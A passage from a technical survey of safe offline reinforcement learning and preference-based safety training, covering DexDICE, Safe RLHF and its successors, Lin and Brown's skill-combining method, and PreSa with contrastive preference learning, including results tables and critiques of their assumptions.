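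The theorem also covers only the ideal policy. The trained policy samples actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability. On six tasks, an average of 15% of its steps fell outside the estimated support, and on one running task 38% did. Seo and colleagues tested a filter that nudges each proposed action until the classifier accepts it or the search reaches its limit. The filter reduced the average to 0.9%, normalised cost from 0.45 to 0.36, and return from 0.65 to 0.62. On the running task, it removed nearly all the steps outside the support, but cost only fell from 0.26 to 0.25, so most of those steps were probably harmless.

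### Hard cases

The method needs the safe and high-performing demonstrations to share some state-action pairs, and those pairs must connect into behaviour that a policy can carry out. No single trajectory has to be both safe and high-performing. If the two sets never contain the same action in the same state, the divergence from the high-performing set is infinite for every allowed policy, and the learner can do no better than imitate the safe set.

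One of the circling tasks comes close to this. Only 3% of its high-performing trajectories were safe, and DexDICE reached a normalised return of 0.27 at a cost of 0.27. Constrained Decision Transformer, trained with the true rewards and costs, reached 0.57 at a cost of 0.75. So a much better safe policy was possible, although the lack of overlap may not be the only reason DexDICE did not find it.

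Another problem is that DexDICE treats safe actions as unsafe if the cautious experts never tried them. For example, if none of them ever overtakes, it treats overtaking as unsafe even if the pool contains hundreds of harmless examples. A person could correct this by reviewing clips of fast drivers overtaking and adding the safe ones to the safe set.

The opposite problem arises when something is acceptable only in small amounts. Suppose touching the kerb incurs a cost of 1 per step, and safe drivers touch it on 20 of 1,000 steps while fast drivers touch it on 60. The safe drivers are within the budget of 25, so kerb contact is part of the safe support. A policy can then touch the kerb as often as the fast drivers do, at a cost of 60, without leaving the support. A cutoff that rejects 1% of safe steps can't remove a behaviour that makes up 2% of them. A closeness penalty handles this case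 better because it depends on how often a behaviour occurs. Seo and colleagues use a hard constraint that allows no cost, which avoids the problem in theory but not in benchmark data with a positive budget.

### The DSRL comparison

Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on all 38 DSRL tasks. For each task, they drew ten trajectories with a cost below the limit and ten with a return above the 90th percentile of the safe trajectories, whatever their cost. They used the task's whole dataset, which contained between 651 and 5,728 trajectories, as the unlabelled pool. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran each final policy for 50 episodes.

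DemoDICE-S and DemoDICE-U both replace the support constraint with a closeness penalty. DemoDICE-S learns its policy from the safe demonstrations, and DemoDICE-U learns it from the pool. TraC is an offline safe reinforcement learning method that normally uses true rewards and costs, but here it received labels guessed by DexDICE's classifiers. The first three result columns give normalised return and cost:

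| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit | Tasks with best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning high performers | 0.46, 1.99 | 0.57, 1.47 | 0.76, 1.68 | 5 | 1 |
| DemoDICE-S | 0.27, 0.68 | 0.46, 1.02 | 0.33, 0.28 | 32 | 9 |
| DemoDICE-U | 0.47, 1.84 | 0.63, 1.41 | 0.71, 1.79 | 12 | 5 |
| TraC, guessed labels | 0.19, 0.86 | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.23, 0.04 | 29 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 0.37, 0.71 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.69 | 31 | 19 |

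The last column counts ties for every method involved. DexDICE was about as safe as DemoDICE-S but earned more return in every suite, as the argument for a support constraint predicts. However, DemoDICE-S learned its policy from only ten trajectories, while DexDICE had the whole pool, so part of the gap in return may come from the amount of data. DemoDICE-U also used the pool, but its penalty (α = 0.1) was too weak to keep it within the limit on most tasks. The grid experiment is cleaner evidence for the support constraint because both methods had the same information.

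In its seven failures, DexDICE exceeded the limit by 7% to 100%, with the largest excess on a car-circling task. Given the true rewards and costs, FISOR stayed within the limit on 34 tasks, though usually with lower returns. SafeDICE, which used unsafe demonstrations instead of safe ones, stayed within it on 18.

### The robot test

The real-robot experiment used one indoor arena with two obstacles between the start and the goal. The pool consisted of the operator's 114 joystick runs, ten of them deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately cautious. Seo and colleagues checked the trained policies in a simulator calibrated to the robot before running them on the hardware. They counted a violation whenever the nearest obstacle was less than 0.65 metres from the robot, which has a radius of 0.62 metres.

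| Method | Trials that reached the goal | Average time when successful | Time steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Cloning steps the safe classifier accepts | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |
| FISOR adapted to imitation, guessed costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.9% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

DexDICE took less than half as long as the policy cloned from cautious runs and kept its distance from obstacles throughout. The cloned policy still came too close to them, perhaps because small errors took it off the demonstrated paths. DemoDICE-U was nearly as good as DexDICE, and both of its failures were timeouts after overly cautious detours. With ten trials per method, the difference between eight successes and ten could easily be due to chance, and a policy that fails on one trip in five would still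 complete ten in a row about 11% of the time.

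## Asking about safety separately from task performance

DexDICE keeps safe demonstrations and high-performing ones in separate sets. People who collect preferences face a similar choice. They can ask judges which of two recordings is better overall, or ask one question about the task and another about safety. Asking a single question takes less work, but the answer depends on how much harm the judge will accept for better performance, and the judge never states that amount.

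Suppose two people judge the four drives from the earlier example. Each scores a drive as its return minus *w* times its cost, but the lenient judge uses *w* = 0.1 and the strict judge uses *w* = 0.5:

| Drive | Return | Cost | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 6 | −10 |
| B | 7 | 24 | 4.6 | −5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The lenient judge puts A first, although it is over the budget of 25, and the strict judge puts it last. They agree on only two of the six pairs, preferring C to both B and D. Someone who sees only their answers can't tell whether they disagree about how dangerous A is or about how much danger matters. If asked about the task and safety separately, both judges would rank the drives A, B, C, D for the task and D, C, B, A for safety. The designer can then choose the trade-off, for instance by setting a budget.

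### Safe RLHF

Much of the evidence on asking about safety separately comes from language models. The staged training described earlier, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually fits a single reward to people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits these preferences into helpfulness, its measure of task performance, and harmlessness, its measure of safety. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and each episode ends after one response.

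Dai and colleagues took the questions they asked crowdworkers from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). Workers first label each response as safe or harmful, where safe means it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compare two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and is the only one labeled safe. A worker who had to give one overall preference would need to weigh the completeness of the answer against its harm.

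The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula. The harmlessness comparisons and the labels together train a cost model *C*. For a pair in which workers judged response *y*₁ more harmful than *y*₂, its loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(C(y_1)-C(y_2))}\big) + \log\!\big(1+e^{-s_1 C(y_1)}\big) + \log\!\big(1+e^{-s_2 C(y_2)}\big),$$

where *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two costs. The other two terms push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues justify them with the device described earlier for safety labels, an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of zero.

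For example, suppose the model gives a harmful response a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of 1. The order is right, but the safe response should have a negative cost, and the loss is 0.31 + 0.13 + 1.31 = 1.75. Subtracting 1.5 from both costs reduces the two label terms to 0.95 in total, so the loss falls to 1.26. The comparison term stays at 0.31 because the difference between the costs is unchanged, so training on comparisons alone would not favor this change.

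The last stage trains the language model to maximise its expected reward while keeping the expected cost plus a margin *d* at or below zero. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty, as in the control problems described earlier. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep the cost of every response below zero, but they limited the average because the stricter rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. If nine responses cost −1 each and one costs 9, the average is zero, which meets the limit when *d* is zero even though one response in ten is harmful. Raising *d* above zero rules out this mixture.

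Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this process on Alpaca-7B, a small language model. On test prompts that mostly concerned safety, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. This corresponds to beating the original model in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

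In each round, the model wrote new responses for crowdworkers to judge, and from the second round researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The training was therefore not offline, and an offline learner can't find its remaining failures this way.

### Whether separate questions caused the improvement

To test the effect of asking separate questions, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give one overall preference for each pair of responses from the first round. Pairs of workers agreed on 61.65% of these judgements, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness when they judged the two separately. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the improvement from asking separately is substantial. The researchers also checked a tenth of the answers and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the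 overall ones.

Conventional RLHF on the overall preferences made the model much more helpful but reduced harm far less than Safe RLHF did. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also compared the two approaches and found that separate preferences gave better results on both helpfulness and harmlessness. These comparisons between trained models are harder to interpret than the agreement rates, because Safe RLHF also had safety labels and a different training objective.

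Two experiments by Dai and colleagues show that the training objective and the cost model also matter. In the first, they kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, testing seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable penalty, as judged by GPT-4. In the second, they kept the safety labels but dropped the harmlessness comparisons, using the output of a safety classifier as the cost. This reduced harm much less than the full cost model did. Comparisons show the learner which of two harmful responses is less harmful, while labels only mark both as harmful.

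Asking about safety and task performance separately only helps if people can judge them separately. A worker who finds a response offensive might also mark it as unhelpful. In *BeaverTails*, however, scores from the helpfulness reward model had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which suggests that the workers mostly judged the two separately.

### Later versions of Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model for relying on comparisons. If two responses are both safe but one is slightly worse, training on the comparison raises the worse one's cost and can push it above zero. The label terms in Safe RLHF counteract this error but do not eliminate it, and the combined cost model from all three rounds put about 14% of test responses on the wrong side of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model on safety labels alone and reports about 92% agreement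 with human safety judgements. This is compatible with the poor result Dai and colleagues got with a classifier, because a model can accurately separate safe from harmful responses and still guide training poorly if it gives all harmful responses nearly the same cost.

Others have tried to make the limit itself more reliable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced HC-RLHF, which sets aside some prompts for a final safety test. During training, the method adds a margin to the estimated cost, because a model that only just meets the limit on its training prompts may well exceed it on new ones. It then computes an upper bound on the expected cost from the *m* prompts in the test set and releases the model only if

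$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where C̄ is the average cost, *s* is its standard deviation across responses, τ is the limit, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

In an invented example, the average cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 3, the limit is zero, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of releasing an unsafe model. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is −0.04 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is 0.02 and the same model fails. The method is more cautious when there is less evidence, whereas Safe RLHF would treat both estimates alike.

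Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF's chance of releasing a model with an expected cost above the limit is no higher than the chosen risk. The proof assumes that average costs are roughly normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. In 30 runs at a 10% risk, HC-RLHF never released a model that exceeded the limit. It was also run once at each of five limits and met them all, while Chittepu and colleagues' version of Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response better for harmlessness on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

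The guarantee covers the learned cost, which is a serious limitation here because Chittepu and colleagues leave out the label terms and train the cost model on comparisons alone. As with safety preferences between segments, comparisons leave the zero point arbitrary. It can even differ between prompts, because people always compare responses to the same prompt. Zero therefore no longer separates safe responses from harmful ones, and a model could pass the test with high confidence even though people would label many of its responses harmful. The Safe RLHF baseline used the same cost model, so it also lacked the labels that set the zero point in the original method.

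*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between whole cost distributions. The new model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This rules out a model that lowers its average cost but causes rare disasters more often. It also avoids part of the problem with the zero point, since adding the same constant to every cost shifts both distributions equally. But the condition only guarantees that the new model is no worse than the reference, which may be unsafe.

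Other successors need less computation or are easier to adjust. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

### The case for overall preferences

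All of these methods require the people collecting the data to ask about safety. Many existing datasets instead contain overall preferences from people with different goals. Lin and Brown argue that such data can still be used to learn safety standards, because people who disagree about the task often share them. For example, some judges may want a robot to go north and others may want it to go south, but none of them want it to hit a wall. Lin and Brown try to extract this shared standard and apply it to a new task whose known reward doesn't account for safety.

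Their first theorem assumes the condition given earlier, that the shared penalty *K* for an unsafe step exceeds 2*L r*<sub>max</sub>. For trajectories of 10 steps with task rewards between −1 and 1, *K* must be above 20. Every judge then prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. The theorem also shows that, with unlimited data, a single reward learned from everyone's preferences will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

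The proof relies on an earlier result about the Bradley-Terry model. When judges with different goals supply the answers, the learned score ranks trajectories by how often they win against the alternatives, averaged over all judges. If every judge prefers one trajectory to another, the preferred one also beats everything the other beats, so its average is higher.

The experiments did not meet the theorem's condition. Lin and Brown used a penalty of 10 because larger ones made it hard to train the policies that generated the data. Their simulated judges compared segments of 16 or 64 steps. If rewards go up to 1, the theorem requires a penalty above 32 for the shorter segments and above 128 for the longer ones. Some judges could therefore prefer a segment with a brief violation to a safe segment with less reward. With these rewards, they would still rank a segment with 13 or more unsafe steps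 below every safe one, which may be why the method worked in practice.

### When one group supplies most of the data

The second theorem describes how a majority can take over the learned reward. Suppose a judge's goal accounts for a share *p* of the preferences, and there are *n* trajectories. Take every pair of trajectories on which judges with different goals disagree, and count how many trajectories fall between the two in the majority's ranking. Let *m* be the smallest of these counts. The learned reward will reproduce the majority's ranking exactly if

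$$p > \frac{n-1}{n+m}.$$

The two judges of the four drives illustrate this. The lenient judge prefers A to all three other drives, and the strict judge prefers it to none. The lenient judge prefers C to two drives, and the strict judge prefers it to all three. If lenient judges supply a share *p* of the preferences, A wins 3*p* comparisons on average and C wins 3 − *p*, so A comes first when *p* exceeds 3/4. The theorem gives the same threshold, because the judges disagree about A and C, which are next to each other in the lenient ranking, so *m* is 0. When *p* is above 3/4, the strict judges' answers have no effect on the ranking.

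Even an equal split of judges gives a poor result. C comes first with an average of 2.5 wins, followed by A with 1.5, and B and D with 1 each. A is over budget and half of the judges put it last, yet it ranks above B and D, which are within budget.

With many trajectories, the threshold can be close to 100%. For 1,000 trajectories, it is 99.9% if the judges disagree about any two neighbours in the majority's ranking. But a smaller majority can distort the reward without controlling the whole ranking. Lin and Brown tested this by giving one goal ten times as much data as each other goal (91% of the data with two goals, 77% with four). In one task, the majority wanted a rolling ball to stay still along one axis, while the minority wanted it to move at a speed of 5. The learned reward still favoured safe trajectories but overrated those that suited the majority.

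This matters when a designer adds the learned reward to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown tried

$$(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}} + \omega\,\hat{r},$$

where *r̂* is the learned reward and ω is its weight. With the unbalanced data and ω = 0.1, policies performed well but were often unsafe. At ω = 0.9 they were safe, but they performed well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal. A designer could look for a better weight in between, but checking whether a weight is safe requires the true cost or another round of human judgements.

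### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown's solution is to learn separate behaviours for different kinds of judges and combine those behaviours on the new task. It has three stages:

1. A neural network reads a set of 16 comparisons from one judge and summarises that judge's tastes in four numbers, *z*. A reward model then learns to predict the judge's answers from *z*.
2. Offline training produces a policy for each value of *z*. Lin and Brown call these policies skills.
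3. A high-level policy learns to choose a skill at every step of the new task. The skills themselves no longer change.

If π<sub>high</sub> chooses the skill and π<sub>low</sub> carries it out, the last stage solves

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{high}}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\text{low}}(\cdot\mid s_t,z_t),\quad z_t=\pi_{\text{high}}(s_t).$$

This objective has no safety term. Every skill is meant to come from a judge who dislikes unsafe behaviour, so the high-level policy should have only safe behaviour to choose from. In one task, the judges wanted a robot to reach the four corners of a map while avoiding hazards. The new tasks put the goal elsewhere on the map, and the high-level policy could get there by switching among the skills for reaching corners. Training also includes a term that discourages unusual values of *z*, which might not correspond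 to any judge.

The method requires a record of which answers came from the same judge, but not of what each judge wants. Policies were less safe when each judge made fewer comparisons, even with the same total amount of data. Lin and Brown's explanation is that a judge who compares two unsafe segments still has to prefer one of them. If there are few other answers from that judge, the network may treat the less dangerous segment as something the judge wants.

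Lin and Brown tested the method on six simulated tasks with three random seeds. In the table below, a return of 1 matches Constrained Decision Transformer, which was given the true safety cost, and 0 matches random actions. Cost is divided by the cost of a policy trained on the task reward alone, so a policy with a cost below 1 may still exceed a budget.

| Method | Safety information | Return | Cost |
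|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | True cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward alone | None | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned safety reward | Safety preferences | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, ω = 0.5 | Overall preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills trained on a learned reward | Overall preferences | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills trained directly on preferences | Overall preferences | 0.92 | 0.02 |

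The skills removed nearly all of the unsafe behaviour without a separate judgement about safety. When one goal supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, the skills' returns fell by only 0.01 or 0.02 and costs stayed at or below 0.04. Adding the rewards together gave an average cost of 0.45 on the same data, although that average includes weights a sensible designer would avoid.

Small fractions on this scale can still mean many violations. On a running task, a cost of 0.107 for the added rewards meant 74 violations per episode, compared with about 3 and 12 for the two kinds of skills.

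The table also supports asking about safety separately. Safety preferences gave a higher return than either kind of skill and an equal or lower cost, with a much simpler method. When the policies could practise on the new task, safety preferences and the skills performed about equally well. Lin and Brown's results are therefore a good reason to use existing overall preferences, but they give no reason to prefer overall questions when collecting new data.

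Lin and Brown also ran a small text experiment in which a policy chose between two responses about pets. Half of the test pairs contained a harmful response. A policy optimised only for the new task's reward scored 0.95 but chose harmful responses 24% of the time. The skill-based policy scored 0.75 and chose none. If the task reward favoured the harmful response in half of the pairs that contained one, a safe policy could score at most 0.75.

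### Where the shared standard may fail

The skills are better suited to a ban on unsafe steps than to a cost budget. In Lin and Brown's example of a two-step task, one skill incurs a cost of 1 only at the first step and another incurs a cost of 1 only at the second. Each skill alone stays within a budget of 1, but a policy that switches from the first skill to the second can incur a cost of 2. Requiring the high-level policy to keep one skill for the whole episode solves this problem but leaves it less able to handle new tasks.

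A budget also weakens the agreement that the method relies on. If three judges would accept costs of up to 10, 25 and 50, the only limit they all support is 50. Lin and Brown acknowledge this and define the shared standard in such cases as the most permissive judge's limit. A designer who needs to stay within 25 can't get that limit from what the judges agree on.

Real judges may disagree even about what is dangerous, whereas the simulated judges all used the same penalty and the same definition of an unsafe step. In Dai and colleagues' data, workers agreed on which response was less harmful only about two thirds of the time, slightly less often than they agreed on helpfulness. Some of those disagreements were probably about pairs of harmless responses, where a mistake matters little. But when Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of their judges' answers, the policies became less safe while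 their returns hardly changed. Anyone who looked only at task performance could therefore miss disagreement about safety.

### A driving study with real people

Gong and colleagues used human judgements of simulated driving to compare asking about safety and task performance separately with asking for one overall preference. The car had to cross an intersection or make a U-turn as quickly as possible without colliding. They trained their own method, PreSa, on task preferences and safety labels. For comparison, they trained a policy on overall preferences with Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which doesn't fit a reward first. People then rated the policies' drives without knowing which method had produced each one.

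| Task | Safe drives, separate feedback | Safe drives, overall preferences | Task rating, overall preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87% | 80% | 0.95 |
| U-turn | 83% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Average | 85% | 77% | 0.91 |

The last column shows task completion relative to PreSa, which scores 1. Separate feedback gave better results on both measures in both tasks, so the extra safety did not come from driving too cautiously to finish.

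The study was small, with 60 drives per method (ten for each of three random seeds on each task). The averages correspond to about 51 safe drives with separate feedback and 46 with overall preferences. If the two methods were equally safe and all drives were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

PreSa and CPL also differed in more than the question asked. For each pair of clips, PreSa used three answers (a task preference and two safety labels), while CPL used one overall preference. Their training objectives were also different. A cleaner experiment would collect the same number of answers of each kind and keep the algorithms as similar as possible.

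The choice of algorithm can matter a lot. Gong and colleagues adapted a third method, Safe RLHF, to driving. It also used separate feedback, but only 63% of its drives were safe, 22 percentage points below PreSa and 14 below the policy trained on overall preferences.

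## Training a policy directly on preferences and safety labels

Safe RLHF fits a reward model and a cost model to human feedback, then trains a policy against both. Gong and colleagues argue that this suits language models, where an episode is a single response, but not control tasks with hundreds of steps, where errors in the two models accumulate. Their method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), trains the policy directly on task preferences and safety labels, without either model.

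### Do errors accumulate less without the models?

Suppose a cost model underestimates harm by 0.01 per step. This hardly matters in a one-step episode, but over 1,000 steps the error adds up to 10, so a policy with a predicted cost of 25 has a true cost of 35.

Skipping the models removes this source of error, but some of the difficulty comes from the feedback itself. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learners that receive one noisy estimate of each trajectory's return instead of a reward for every step. It proves that the number of trajectories needed to get within a fixed distance of the best return can grow as H⁴, where H is the number of steps. The corresponding lower bound for a learner that sees every reward grows as H³, so doubling H multiplies the bound by 16 with trajectory-level feedback and by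 8 with per-step rewards.

The H⁴ limit applies to every learner, whether or not it fits a reward model. Ren and Xie's method fits one and reaches the limit. Their version for preferences between whole trajectories has an error bound that grows with task length at the same rate, apart from factors that depend on how informative the preference labels are. So in theory, fitting a reward model need not be what makes long tasks hard.

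Learning from yes-or-no labels can require far more trajectories. Suppose a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, just as one unsafe step can make a whole trajectory unsafe. Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed to learn to maximise the chance of success can then double with each added step. For a 20-step task, their bound exceeds 260,000 trajectories. This is a worst case, in which almost every recorded trajectory fails at some step, so nearly all the labels are the same.

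A policy trained without models also accumulates errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode when actions are continuous, like steering angles, even in a stable system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder for discrete actions, but cites proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot rule it out in continuous control. PreSa starts from a cloned policy and chooses continuous actions, so it has no obvious protection against this problem. Its advantages are mostly practical, as it has fewer networks to fit and no separate reinforcement learning stage that could exploit the networks' errors.

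### Contrastive preference learning

PreSa learns from task preferences with contrastive preference learning (CPL). *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for tasks without a safety limit.

The Bradley-Terry model needs a score for each segment, and most methods use total reward. Hejna and colleagues argue that this is a poor model of human judgement. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, two segments that never reach it have the same total, but a person would prefer one that moves towards the goal to one that moves away. Hejna and colleagues instead score a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fell short of the best ones available.

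The optimal advantage A\*(s, a) expresses this for a single step. It is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected return from acting optimally straight away. A segment's score is the sum of its advantages. If the optimal policy π\* is defined as the one that earns the most reward after a penalty for departing from a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, then

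$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where α is the strength of the penalty. An action is better than average exactly when the optimal policy takes it more often than the reference policy does. This means the policy can replace the advantage in the Bradley-Terry formula. Without discounting, the probability that a judge prefers σ⁺ to σ⁻ becomes

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \operatorname{sig}\!\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big),$$

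where sig(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Training changes π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the result is already a policy.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well. Suppose people prefer braking to accelerating in three of every four comparisons, and no comparison includes swerving. In the basic version of CPL, which has no reference policy, any policy that brakes three times as often as it accelerates has the lowest possible loss. Such a policy could brake 75% of the time and accelerate 25%, or brake 7.5%, accelerate 2.5% and swerve 90%.

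Their remedy is to multiply the score of the losing segment by a number below 1. Log-probabilities are negative, so a policy that makes all the recorded actions unlikely now has a higher loss. With a multiplier of 0.5 and α = 1, the average loss in this example is 0.76 for the first policy and 1.47 for the one that swerves. Without the multiplier, both have a loss of 0.56.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison per segment, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that fits a reward and then runs offline reinforcement learning. When the policies learned from images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. Results with 100 or 500 real human preferences were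 mixed. CPL scored 109 against 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on a walking dataset. In those tests, CPL also relied on a learned model of people's answers to label extra pairs.

### Two assumptions about the log

CPL's score assumes that whoever produced a segment acted optimally afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that this assumption misleads the learner when a log mixes good and bad policies. Suppose one driver takes the faster road but drives it badly, while another takes the slower road and drives it well. If judges prefer the second trip, a learner that assumes both drivers drove optimally may conclude that the slower road is better. Cho and colleagues correct for this by recording which policy produced each segment. The problem could arise in DSRL, which pools trajectories from many policies, but PreSa doesn't correct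 for it. With human drivers, the exact policies wouldn't be available to record.

The other assumption is that judges go by regret. Gong and colleagues instead compute their synthetic preferences from total recorded reward, because finding the optimal advantages would mean solving every task first. They justify this by noting that the advantage is a reshaped version of the reward and leads to the same optimal policy. That is true for a learner that runs reinforcement learning on the score, but CPL turns the score directly into action probabilities. Without discounting or random transitions, the two totals are related by

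$$\sum_{\sigma} A^* = \sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}),$$

where V\* is the best return available from a state. A car that starts near the finish and dawdles across it can collect more reward than a car that drives perfectly but starts far away. By regret, the second car did better. Preferences based on reward can therefore teach the policy to favour actions that pay off within the segment over those that pay off later.

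### How PreSa uses safety labels

PreSa first clones all the recorded segments to get a reference policy. It then gives every segment a safety score of the same form as in CPL:

$$\psi_\pi(\sigma) = \beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The score is positive if training has made the recorded actions more likely and negative if it has made them less likely. The weight β scales the score.

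PreSa compares each score with a reference point *z*, the average score of the segments in the data. This idea comes from prospect theory, a model in behavioural economics in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Earlier work applied it to yes-or-no feedback on language models. If *y* is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, PreSa defines the probability of classifying the segment correctly as

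$$p(\sigma) = \operatorname{sig}\big(y\,(\psi_\pi(\sigma) - z)\big).$$

The safety loss is the weighted average of 1 − *p*. Reducing this loss pushes safe segments above the reference point and unsafe ones below. The weights prevent the larger group from dominating, and removing them raised the mean normalised cost from 0.29 to 3.72 on four BulletGym tasks.

To combine safety with the task, PreSa minimises the CPL loss while requiring the average of *p* to be at least a threshold δ. With the safety weights left out, the training objective is

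$$\min_\pi\max_{\nu\ge 0}\ L_{\text{CPL}}(\pi) + \nu\,\big(\delta - \mathbb{E}[p(\sigma)]\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier ν rises when the average is below δ and falls when the average is above δ. It enforces a level of classification accuracy here, rather than the cost budget of the usual constrained problem.

Consider one update in SafetyGym, where δ is 0.9. A safe segment scores 0.2 above the reference point, so *p* = sig(0.2) = 0.55. To reach 0.9, it has to score about 2.2 above. If the whole batch averages 0.55, the shortfall is 0.35, and at the learning rate of 0.0005, ν rises by 0.000175. The same update makes the segment's recorded actions more likely. The strength of this push is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which depends on how far the segment is on the correct side:

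| Distance on the correct side of the reference point | Probability of correct classification | Relative push |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The push fades for segments that are already scored correctly, as it should, but also for those that are scored badly wrong. An unsafe segment that scores 4 above the reference point gets about a fourteenth of the push that a borderline segment gets, so training may leave the worst mistakes uncorrected.

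The policy network outputs a single action for each state, and Gong and colleagues use the negative squared distance between that action and the recorded one as the recorded action's log-probability. Suppose a safe driver steered at 0.5 and the reference policy would steer at 0.3. If the new policy steers at 0.4, the squared distance falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so the log-probability rises by 0.03. With β = 1, the same gain at every step of a 64-step segment raises the segment's score by 1.92. A small shift in every action is therefore enough to change a segment's classification.

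For an unsafe segment, training moves the policy's action away from the recorded one. If an unsafe driver steered at 0.5, the policy may move to 0.2 or −0.3, and the label gives no information about which of these is safe. Both terms of the objective depend only on relative scores. If the scores of all segments fall by the same amount, the reference point falls with them and neither term changes, even though the policy is now less like everything in the log. Hejna and colleagues added their multiplier to prevent this, but PreSa's objective has no equivalent.

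### What the proofs cover

Gong and colleagues first define a policy as acceptable only if it classifies every labelled segment correctly with probability at least δ. But PreSa solves a problem that requires only the average probability to reach δ. If nine segments have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.09, the average is 0.90, so the policy passes for any δ up to 0.90. The tenth could be an unsafe segment scoring 2.3 above the reference point, which means training has made its actions more likely.

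One of their two lemmas states that a segment's distance from the reference point equals the log-probability of the segment under the policy, minus the reference point, plus constants. The proof treats the log-probability under the reference policy as one of these constants. That term doesn't change during training, so the policy still moves in the intended direction. But it differs from segment to segment, so the score doesn't show which segments the policy is likely to reproduce.

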